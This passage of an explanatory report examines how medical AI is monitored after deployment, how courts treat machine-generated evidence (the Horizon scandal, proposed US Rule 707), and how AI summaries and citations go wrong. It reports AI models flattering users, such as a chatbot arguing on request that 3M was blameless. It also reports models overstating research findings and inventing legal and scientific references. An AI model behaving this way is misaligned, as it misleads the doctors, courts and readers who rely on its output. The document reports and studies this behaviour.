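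Hospitals therefore need to collect results across many patients. If the share of women with a score of 10 jumps in the week after a scanner upgrade, something has probably changed in the images. A change in the recall rate takes a little longer to show. During MASAI, the researchers compared this rate with the clinic's earlier average of 2.1 per cent, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, at which they could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women; it was finding 6.1. A hospital can also run a new system on local patients and compare its output with their diagnoses before letting it influence any decisions.

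European medical-device law puts part of this duty on manufacturers by requiring them to monitor their products after sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements on data, robustness and human oversight, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed these until August 2028 for most AI-enabled medical devices. Sánchez warns that a doctor can satisfy a rule on human oversight by countersigning the software's recommendation without examining it. He suggests studying how often doctors overrule a system, but that rate is hard to interpret, since a doctor who never disagrees may be careless or may be using an excellent system.

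Doctors' performance can also change. AI-supported reading found 20 per cent more cancers than ordinary reading in the first 80,000 women in MASAI, and 29 per cent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the software better and come to trust it more. Greater trust could also make them less alert to its mistakes. At four Polish colonoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes during those months could explain the fall, but a hospital that expects its doctors to catch the software's errors has reason to test the doctors without it occasionally.

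A manufacturer can release several new versions of its software before a trial of an earlier version produces its most informative results. The radiologists in MASAI began using Transpara 1.7.0 in 2021, and the findings on interval cancers came out in January 2026. The researchers therefore planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run later versions on them and compare the scores with the known diagnoses. This comparison can reveal that an update misses cancers the old version flagged, but it cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores. A hospital that installs the update therefore still has to track its recalls and interval cancers.

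## Machine output as evidence in court

A court seldom learns afterwards whether a disputed machine output was right, whereas a hospital can check its software against later diagnoses. Judges therefore need a default rule for who must prove what before a jury may rely on the output. English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a rule that would instead require anyone offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert to prove first that it was reliable.

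### From section 69 to the presumption

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English law once required a party using a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts stated in it to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

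Courts accepted simple proof of this. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that her shop's tills had been working, because she knew how they were used and said they had given no trouble. The section could also lead to arguments about faults that did not matter. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), the defence argued that a breath-testing machine's alcohol readings were inadmissible because its clock was wrong, and the prosecution had to go to the House of Lords to win.

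The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in data entry, and that section 69 did little about either. It also thought that computers were becoming too complex to certify fully, and that a person who received a printout from somebody else's machine might not know how well the machine had been working. The section was also inconsistent, since it applied to a printout offered as evidence but not to the same printout when an expert used it to form an opinion. The Commission was content to rely on an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

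Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption has applied to computers since 2000. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that it is rebuttable. If the other side can show that the software may not have been functioning correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. The presumption closely resembles Burge's Acceptance Principle, applied to devices, and is safe only if faults are usually discovered.

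A program can process millions of transactions correctly and fail only when two events coincide, and the resulting wrong figure looks like any other. In its first argument, the Law Commission assumed instead that errors would be apparent.

### How the Post Office used Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. It also investigated and prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, for theft, fraud or false accounting.

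Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. One fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where the screen froze while someone was confirming the receipt of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the enter key recorded the same delivery again. Horizon recorded £32,000 in total, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A sub-postmaster could compare the total on her terminal with the cash in her safe, but she could not see Fujitsu's log of known errors or that its staff could change branch accounts remotely. To rebut the presumption that Horizon was working properly, she needed evidence of a fault, and that evidence was held by the Post Office, which was prosecuting her, and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert who tried to investigate Horizon for her 2010 trial, but he did not get all the records he needed. The jury convicted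 her of stealing £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems.

The presumption was therefore only partly to blame. The Post Office, as prosecutor, broke its duty to disclose material that would help the defence. Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters either, since a Post Office employee could have testified, as the store detective did, that the terminals had given no trouble. But under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was working unless a defendant first produced evidence that it might not be.

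A low overall error rate would not have shown that the shortfalls alleged in court were real. If 12,000 branches each produced one account a month and the software showed a false shortfall in 1 account out of 10,000, it would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. Prosecutors had no reason to look at branches whose accounts balanced, so false shortfalls could be common among the cases that reached court even if they were rare among all accounts.

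Published counts of the victims differ because they cover different prosecutors. Counts of around 700, including the widely quoted 736 for 2000 to 2014, cover people the Post Office prosecuted itself. Counts above 900 add cases brought by other public prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

About 550 sub-postmasters proved the faults in a civil case in which their experts could examine Fujitsu's error records. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the early version was not remotely robust. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, but all except about £12 million went to lawyers and the firm that had financed the claim. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who fought alone and represented himself, lost a civil case in 2007 over a shortfall of about £26,000 and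 had to pay about £321,000 of the Post Office's legal costs.

In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, so that people did not have to appeal one by one. The Scottish Parliament passed its own Act, but neither Act changed the presumption.

### Generated or merely recorded

In its 2025 call for evidence, the UK Government asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut. It said any reform should apply to evidence generated by software, including AI, but not to evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover Horizon and automatic fraud detection, but not text messages, digital photographs, breathalyser readouts or reports of what was on a mobile phone. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the Government said it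 would publish a summary of the responses.

A practical reason for the distinction is that computer evidence appears in many driving cases, and the courts would slow down badly if the prosecution had to prove every device reliable from scratch. But the examples do not quite fit the principle. A modern breathalyser typically measures how much infrared light a breath sample absorbs and uses a program to convert that into an alcohol concentration, so it does more than record. The better reason for leaving it out is that technicians can test it on a gas with a known alcohol content, so a breathalyser that nobody had calibrated ought not to benefit from being on the list. Technicians could not test Horizon so simply, because its faults depended on what else was happening in the network.

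### The gap that Rule 707 would close

American federal courts test expert opinions before a jury hears them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the opinion will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. These requirements, which lawyers call the Daubert standards after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, also apply to experts who rely on AI tools.

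A witness who is not an expert might not understand the program that produced the evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. A party that offers an AI-generated estimate of damages today usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Showing that the estimate is authentic means showing that the program produced it, which doesn't guarantee that it is right.

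The committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025. It would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 coming from a witness. According to the National Law Review, the committee's example was a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed something. Without the new rule, the patient's lawyer could offer the report directly and avoid the scrutiny a medical expert would face.

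The published rule exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers and scales. The exemption was sensible in that it would avoid hearings on whether a kitchen scale works, but simplicity is a poor guide to reliability. A simple thermometer can be wrong in full sun, while a laboratory balance with complex electronics may be accurate to a fraction of a milligram. Thermometers and scales deserve lighter scrutiny because technicians can calibrate them and most people know how they go wrong. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that commenters widely considered the exemption vague and unnecessary.

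### The dispute over the rule

Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote to the committee to support the rule after seeing how many earlier comments were negative.

The Department of Justice, which had cast the only vote against publishing the proposed rule, told the committee that parties were not yet presenting much AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. It preferred to have no rule. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and an AI tool that then searches the copy for patterns and infers how people are connected. She thought the inferences needed an expert, though the copy might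 not. Neither side is disinterested, because the rule would give prosecutors more work and defendants more protection.

Others thought the wording covered too much. As the National Law Review notes, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that courts would start demanding proof of reliability for location data and surveillance footage, which they now admit routinely. The Washington Legal Foundation had nearly the opposite worry in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence. More people may try to present an AI system's opinion without an expert if a rule sets out how to do it. A submission for a January hearing held by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued against borrowing Rule 702 at all, on the grounds that judges should not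 have to work out how words written for human experts apply to models and algorithms. The committee answered that separate standards would be worse, because the same output could then face one test with an expert and another without.

The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and it requires the party offering the evidence to notify the other side. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee had considered requiring an expert to testify at trial in every case. This would give the opponent someone to cross-examine and come close to Sparrow and Flenady's demand that a person vouch for the machine. The committee preferred to leave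 open the possibility that a system's record might one day be sufficient without an expert.

In a draft note to the redrafted rule, the committee says judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether its training data represent the people concerned, and whether its records allow someone to reproduce the result. They should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system and whether the opponent can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, though evidence of a low error rate can overcome this. These are close to the conditions for unchecked reliance, with the useful addition that the person harmed by an error gets a chance to look for it.

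The proposed rule no longer exempts simple instruments. Instead, it would exempt facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, which is called taking judicial notice. Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps. The Department of Justice called judicial notice too subjective to protect established technologies. Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised the committee on the rule from the start, expected judges to disagree at first and then settle on a list.

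The new definition of artificial intelligence, taken from a federal statute, is harder to defend. It covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set. Read literally, it includes a thermostat, which decides when to switch on the heating. It may leave out Horizon, which added up transactions without predicting or recommending anything. Roth had suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions", which would probably include a statement that a branch was £24,000 short. It makes little difference to a defendant whether a neural network or ordinary accounting software produced such a statement.

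On 7 May 2026 the evidence committee decided to study the redraft further before asking for a second round of comments. The Standing Committee, which reviews its proposals, did the same on 3 and 4 June and sent the rule back, according to the National Law Review. On 15 October the evidence committee heard from panels of specialists in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

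### When the expert uses the AI system

Calling an expert gives the other side a person to question, but the expert may have used a chatbot too. In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. Victims sued the manufacturer 3M over safety checks its technicians had done, and 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth to give his opinion on the checks. He had never testified as an expert before, and he prepared his report with ChatGPT. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes what happened when the victims' lawyers found out.

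The lawyers discovered the use of AI partly by luck. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), they received 14,000 pages the day before they were due to question Autenrieth under oath, and used the AI model Claude to scan them. They found a five-page list of sources that pointed to ChatGPT. During the questioning, he handed over about 350 pages of his exchanges with the chatbot, which included the request "Show how 3M is 0% at fault". He first denied that AI had written the report, then said it had helped with "formatting and everything else".

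3M dropped him as a witness, so the victims' lawyers called him themselves. They told the jury that AI had written 90 per cent of his report. He replied that using AI was not wrong because he already had an opinion, which his lawyer said he had formed himself after reviewing thousands of pages. The jury found 3M negligent, assigned it 30 per cent of the fault and returned a verdict of $61.5 million. 3M intends to appeal.

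One of the victims' lawyers thinks the testimony affected the outcome, but nobody can tell how much, since the jury also heard the evidence about the safety checks. The exchanges show why the text of Autenrieth's report was poor evidence for his opinion, though not that the opinion was wrong. A chatbot told to argue that 3M was blameless is likely to do so whether or not 3M was at fault. Maura Grossman, who supports Rule 707, told CBS News that these systems "are sycophantic, they try to please you". An expert who wanted to use a chatbot to check his own opinion could also ask it to argue against his client, and see which arguments he could not answer.

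Rule 707 would not cover a case like this even in federal court, because an expert testified. Cross-examination worked here because the lawyers had the prompts, but it is unclear when an expert has to hand them over. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the foundation to produce the prompts that its expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used to select documents from the defendants' files. The judge reasoned that the selection was part of her method, which the defendants were entitled to examine. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. Without such records, lawyers may have to guess from the writing style whether an expert used AI. Apple once argued that an expert must have used AI because her corrected report contained more dashes, but the court was not persuaded.

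### Roth's machine witnesses and Bellin's hearsay rule

Rule 707 treats a machine's conclusion as if an expert had given it. Two legal scholars start from testimony in general, which leads them to different safeguards. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth argued that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, as a witness's word does. A witness may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember or have seen badly, while a machine may be designed to give false results, present them misleadingly or reach them by unsound analysis. She called the machine's failings black box dangers, because a jury that sees only the output cannot detect them.

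Roth did not think that the usual remedies for doubtful human testimony would work on machines, since nobody can put a program under oath or observe its demeanour. She suggested standards for designing and operating machines, access to the program before trial, and corroboration where relying on its output alone would be too risky. Opponents could also impeach a machine, which means attacking its credibility in court, by showing that it had given inconsistent results. Comparing its results with another program's can sometimes help. In a New York murder case in 2016, two programs analysed the same mixed DNA sample, and only one linked the defendant to it. The disagreement could not show which program was right, but it gave the court a reason to examine at least one of them more closely.

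Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University would make a smaller change. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's article, which addresses the same gap as Rule 707. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the defence could object that it was hearsay, a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it states is true. American rules define hearsay as something a person said, so the definition doesn't cover a chatbot's answer. Bellin would extend it to statements by AI systems. Courts could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which of these statements to admit, as they do with human statements.

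Furman's committee had considered hearsay and thought it did not fit. The rule against hearsay exists because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent speaker. The usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court, which is impossible with an AI system. But that seems a better reason to exclude its statements than to admit them freely, because the jury has lost the same protection and nobody can restore it. The main difficulty is with the exceptions to the rule, such as the one for a company's routine records. Judges admit these partly because the company depends on their accuracy and employees have a duty to keep them properly. Horizon's accounts were routine business records, yet they contained errors. An AI-generated record can be just as routine and still contain an error that no employee would notice.

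Bellin writes in the abstract that the proposed federal rule "did not survive its public comment period". This is true of the published text, but the committee has continued to work on the redraft. The two approaches are also compatible, since the hearsay rule could exclude a stray remark about ChatGPT's output and Rule 707 could govern a forensic program that a party wants the jury to take seriously.

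### What each approach lets a defendant test

Suppose a police officer runs a robber's picture through a facial recognition program, and the defendant is among the matches. The database contains a million faces, and the program wrongly matches an unrelated face once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search should produce about ten false matches, plus the robber if he is in the database. The match is a reason to investigate the defendant but, without other evidence, a very weak reason to convict him. His lawyer can explain this to the jury only if she knows the size of the database and the program's error rate.

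The English presumption would do little to help her find out, because it concerns whether the program was operating correctly, and a program working as designed will still produce the ten false matches. She could argue that the match is weak evidence, but she would need the figures, and an expert to explain them if the jury found them hard to follow. The prosecution saves money when the software was right, but an innocent defendant bears the harm when it was wrong.

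Under the redrafted Rule 707, the prosecution would have to notify her in advance and would ordinarily have to find an expert who could show that the program worked on similar images. She could test the error rate before the jury heard about the match, but she might still need her own expert to find the weakness in the prosecution's studies. The same rule would apply to a defendant who wanted to use an AI tool to prove his innocence. The National Law Review cites concern that litigants who can pay for such experts would have an advantage over those who cannot.

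The defense lawyer can make a hearsay objection with almost no effort, and the prosecution would then need an exception or some other way to prove its case. But if the judge accepted the match as a routine police record, her position could be close to the English lawyer's, because under the business records exception the objecting party must show that the record's source or preparation was untrustworthy.

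Roth's proposals would let her examine the program. Her expert could run it on blurred pictures of people known to be innocent, or of the defendant's brother, and see how often it named the wrong man. This would be the most informative test and the most expensive, since somebody has to pay the expert. The program's owner may also refuse to reveal how it works. According to the National Law Review, developers have spent years and large sums on such methods and are reluctant to disclose them. An independent laboratory could reduce the cost by testing each version once and publishing the results for use in every trial involving that version, but it would need the developer's permission or a court order to run the program.

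## AI summaries and references

Anyone who has the source can check a summary against it. Few readers do, since people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original. Researchers, journalists and lawyers have checked thousands of AI outputs and found summaries that overstate their sources and references to articles and court decisions that do not exist.

### Summaries of research papers

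*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. These were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. The team tested the six newest models in March 2025.

The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without giving a number ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a summary as overgeneralising if its conclusion was generalised and the original's was not.

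One abstract reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body-mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model summarized this as dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. The summary changed a past-tense result about the trial's participants into a present-tense claim about young patients in general. It also added the word "safe", although the original conclusion was about blood sugar and weight. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn that the trial lasted half a year or that it compared the drug with a placebo rather than another treatment.

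The table shows how many conclusions out of 100 the models generalised when they summarised the medical abstracts. For the right-hand column, the request also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |
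| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model that received both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower when the randomness in a model's word choice was at its lowest setting than when it was at a typical one.

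Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The advice is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for older versions, since its summaries contained twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. LLaMA also got worse between versions, so an error rate measured on the old version would have been wrong for the new one. The researchers think training may be partly responsible, because human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones.

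These figures measure how often summaries overgeneralised, which is not the same as how often they made false statements. One summary was counted because it said weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract said "was associated", although it kept the comparison group and the restriction to adults with obesity. That change would mislead few readers, whereas the dulaglutide summary could affect a prescription. Scientists also generalise often. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 original abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so the models had few chances to add one.

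The study also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the specialists. If 20 in 100 human summaries had generalised, these odds would mean that about 55 in 100 AI summaries did, which is less than three times as many. The comparison left out Claude, and the specialists were unusually careful writers. A university press office trying to attract attention might have generalised more often than they did.

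### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest audit of AI answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages. In June and July 2025 they assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy and sourcing, and for whether the answers separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

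The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The share rises to 81 per cent if minor problems are included, as the security association ASIS International notes. Sourcing problems were the most common significant problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy. According to the report by the EBU and BBC, 72 per cent of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the other assistants.

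An otherwise correct answer can have a sourcing problem. Suppose an assistant gives the right date for an election but credits it to a BBC article that does not mention the date. The reader then believes the right date for a bad reason, and might have blamed the BBC if the date had been wrong. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists other problems, including sourcing claims that nobody can verify, an overconfident tone, and answers that change with the wording of the question.

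The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences and the EBU has been pressing regulators to act. But they are well placed to know what their own articles contain. The audit scored only AI answers, so it doesn't show how often journalists summarising the same stories in a hurry would have made similar mistakes.

AI answers to questions about BBC news improved somewhat during 2025. In the BBC's first study, published that February, 51 per cent of answers had significant problems, compared with 37 per cent in the later audit. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research body repeated it independently and presented results close to the international ones in January 2026. *Three separate audits, three research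 teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories look respectable.

None of this provides a new figure to compare with the 45 per cent. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event in Geneva, still relied on the 2025 audit. The companies have replaced their models since then, so the old figure describes products that few people now use. It would be a mistake to assume either that the problem persists at the same rate or that it has gone away.

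### Invented references in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the mistake.

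The main count of such incidents is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which nobody had confirmed the use of AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 at the end of 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

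The quarterly case counts for 2026 nevertheless fell, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The fall may shrink, because recent quarters are likely to grow as he learns of more cases. The 2026 quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database contained when 2025 ended. Courts also take time to rule, so a September decision may concern a document written in the spring with an older model.

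The database cannot include an invented case that nobody noticed. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers and litigants used AI without incident. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

Counts of British cases vary with the rules for inclusion. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October, but some are only suspected cases, and an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

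In both countries, most entries involve people without a lawyer, who account for 64 per cent of Lee's entries and 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October. The number of American entries involving lawyers is growing. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026.

Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that cited a nonexistent appeals court decision, misquoted legislation and attributed statements to people who did not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 the appeals court vacated a later order in the case and reassigned the case to another judge.

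Courts mostly respond with warnings and modest fines. In Vaquill's count, the median payment among American lawyers who had to pay was $3,000, and 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. The largest payment, in an Oregon case, was about $110,000. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each in June 2026 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 cases and also found that delay, concealment and blaming others often made the consequences worse.

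Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that similar errors can have very different consequences. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American court system now requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that an authority is cited accurately takes far more work than checking that it exists.

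### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific references are easier to count than legal ones, because large databases list most published papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on a study that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They looked up the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and used AI to separate invented references from those with formatting differences.

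Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that Topaz's team later examined 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. This time the team checked only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and compared the cited title with the title in the databases.

| Period | Biomedical papers with an invented reference | Physical science, engineering and computing papers with a suspect reference |
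|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

Two experts checked 400 of the 1,135 suspect references in the second study and confirmed that 85.8 per cent of the 400 were invented. The rest were false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower than those in the right-hand column. Neither study can prove that AI produced a particular reference, since authors also make mistakes and some may have invented sources themselves.

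In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections, using scholarly databases and, if necessary, Google Scholar. Until late 2022, a fairly steady share of titles failed to match because of misprints or obscure sources. The researchers treated this share as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to AI, rather than judging references one by one. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and 1.91 per cent in SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers that journals have not yet reviewed. Assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025.

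The estimates by Topaz and Zhao differ widely. Topaz's team identified 4,046 invented references in PubMed Central papers over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in the same archive for August 2025 alone. Topaz counted only references that had passed several filters, and so missed many. Zhao's method could count too many if references have become harder to match since 2022 for another reason, such as more citations of unusual sources. Zhao's team consider their figure a lower bound, partly because they ignored references that combined a real title with false details. Both groups agree that the numbers rose steeply, but the total remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

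Zhao's results also show that the usual quality controls miss most invented references. ArXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, has moderators who reject some submissions, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of invented references got past them. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from first posting to journal publication, 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there. Most of the invented references appeared one or two to a paper, among real ones, but HealthDay reports that Topaz's team found a medical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were false.

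Computer scientists have also failed to keep invented references out of their own conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference in three series of language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the latest conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

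Publishers have been slower than courts to act on individual cases. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. The team wants journals to check references automatically before publication and to screen papers already published. ArXiv has begun to penalise authors for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder.

Invented references become harder to detect over time, because other authors copy them and scholarly search engines then list them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because somebody has cited them. Their method accepted a title as real if several papers had consistently cited it, so an invented title that was copied often enough would have passed. Even if a title appears in five bibliographies, all five may be repeating the same mistake.

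### What search has changed

Early language models had to produce references from patterns learned in training, and could combine a real scientist's name with a title that sounded like her work. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented 19.9 to 91.4 per cent of the references they supplied, depending on the model and the test. A model connected to a search engine can look for a paper before citing it.

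Newer models almost never invent academic references, according to an analysis that *Nature* reported in late 2026. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes how researchers tested 20 models released since mid-2024 for 50 behaviours that earlier studies had described. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and it does not show how much of the improvement comes from search. But the change is large enough that the old percentages should not influence anyone's view of a current model.

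Yet the published record kept getting worse at least until early 2026. One reason is that a paper that came out in February may contain references its authors collected a year earlier. Topaz thinks the growth in false references probably reflects wider use of language models, including older ones. Wider use can outweigh better accuracy. If 100 researchers each request a reference from a model that invents 20 per cent of them, they receive 20 false references. If 3,000 researchers use a model that invents 1 per cent, they receive 30.

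Search does not fully remove the problem either. In November 2026 the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* by guestposter (2026) quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering also gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library cites. That rate is out of date, but courts have since dealt with errors from such tools. In a case from April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeal court, blamed a lawyer who had used one from the legal publisher Westlaw.

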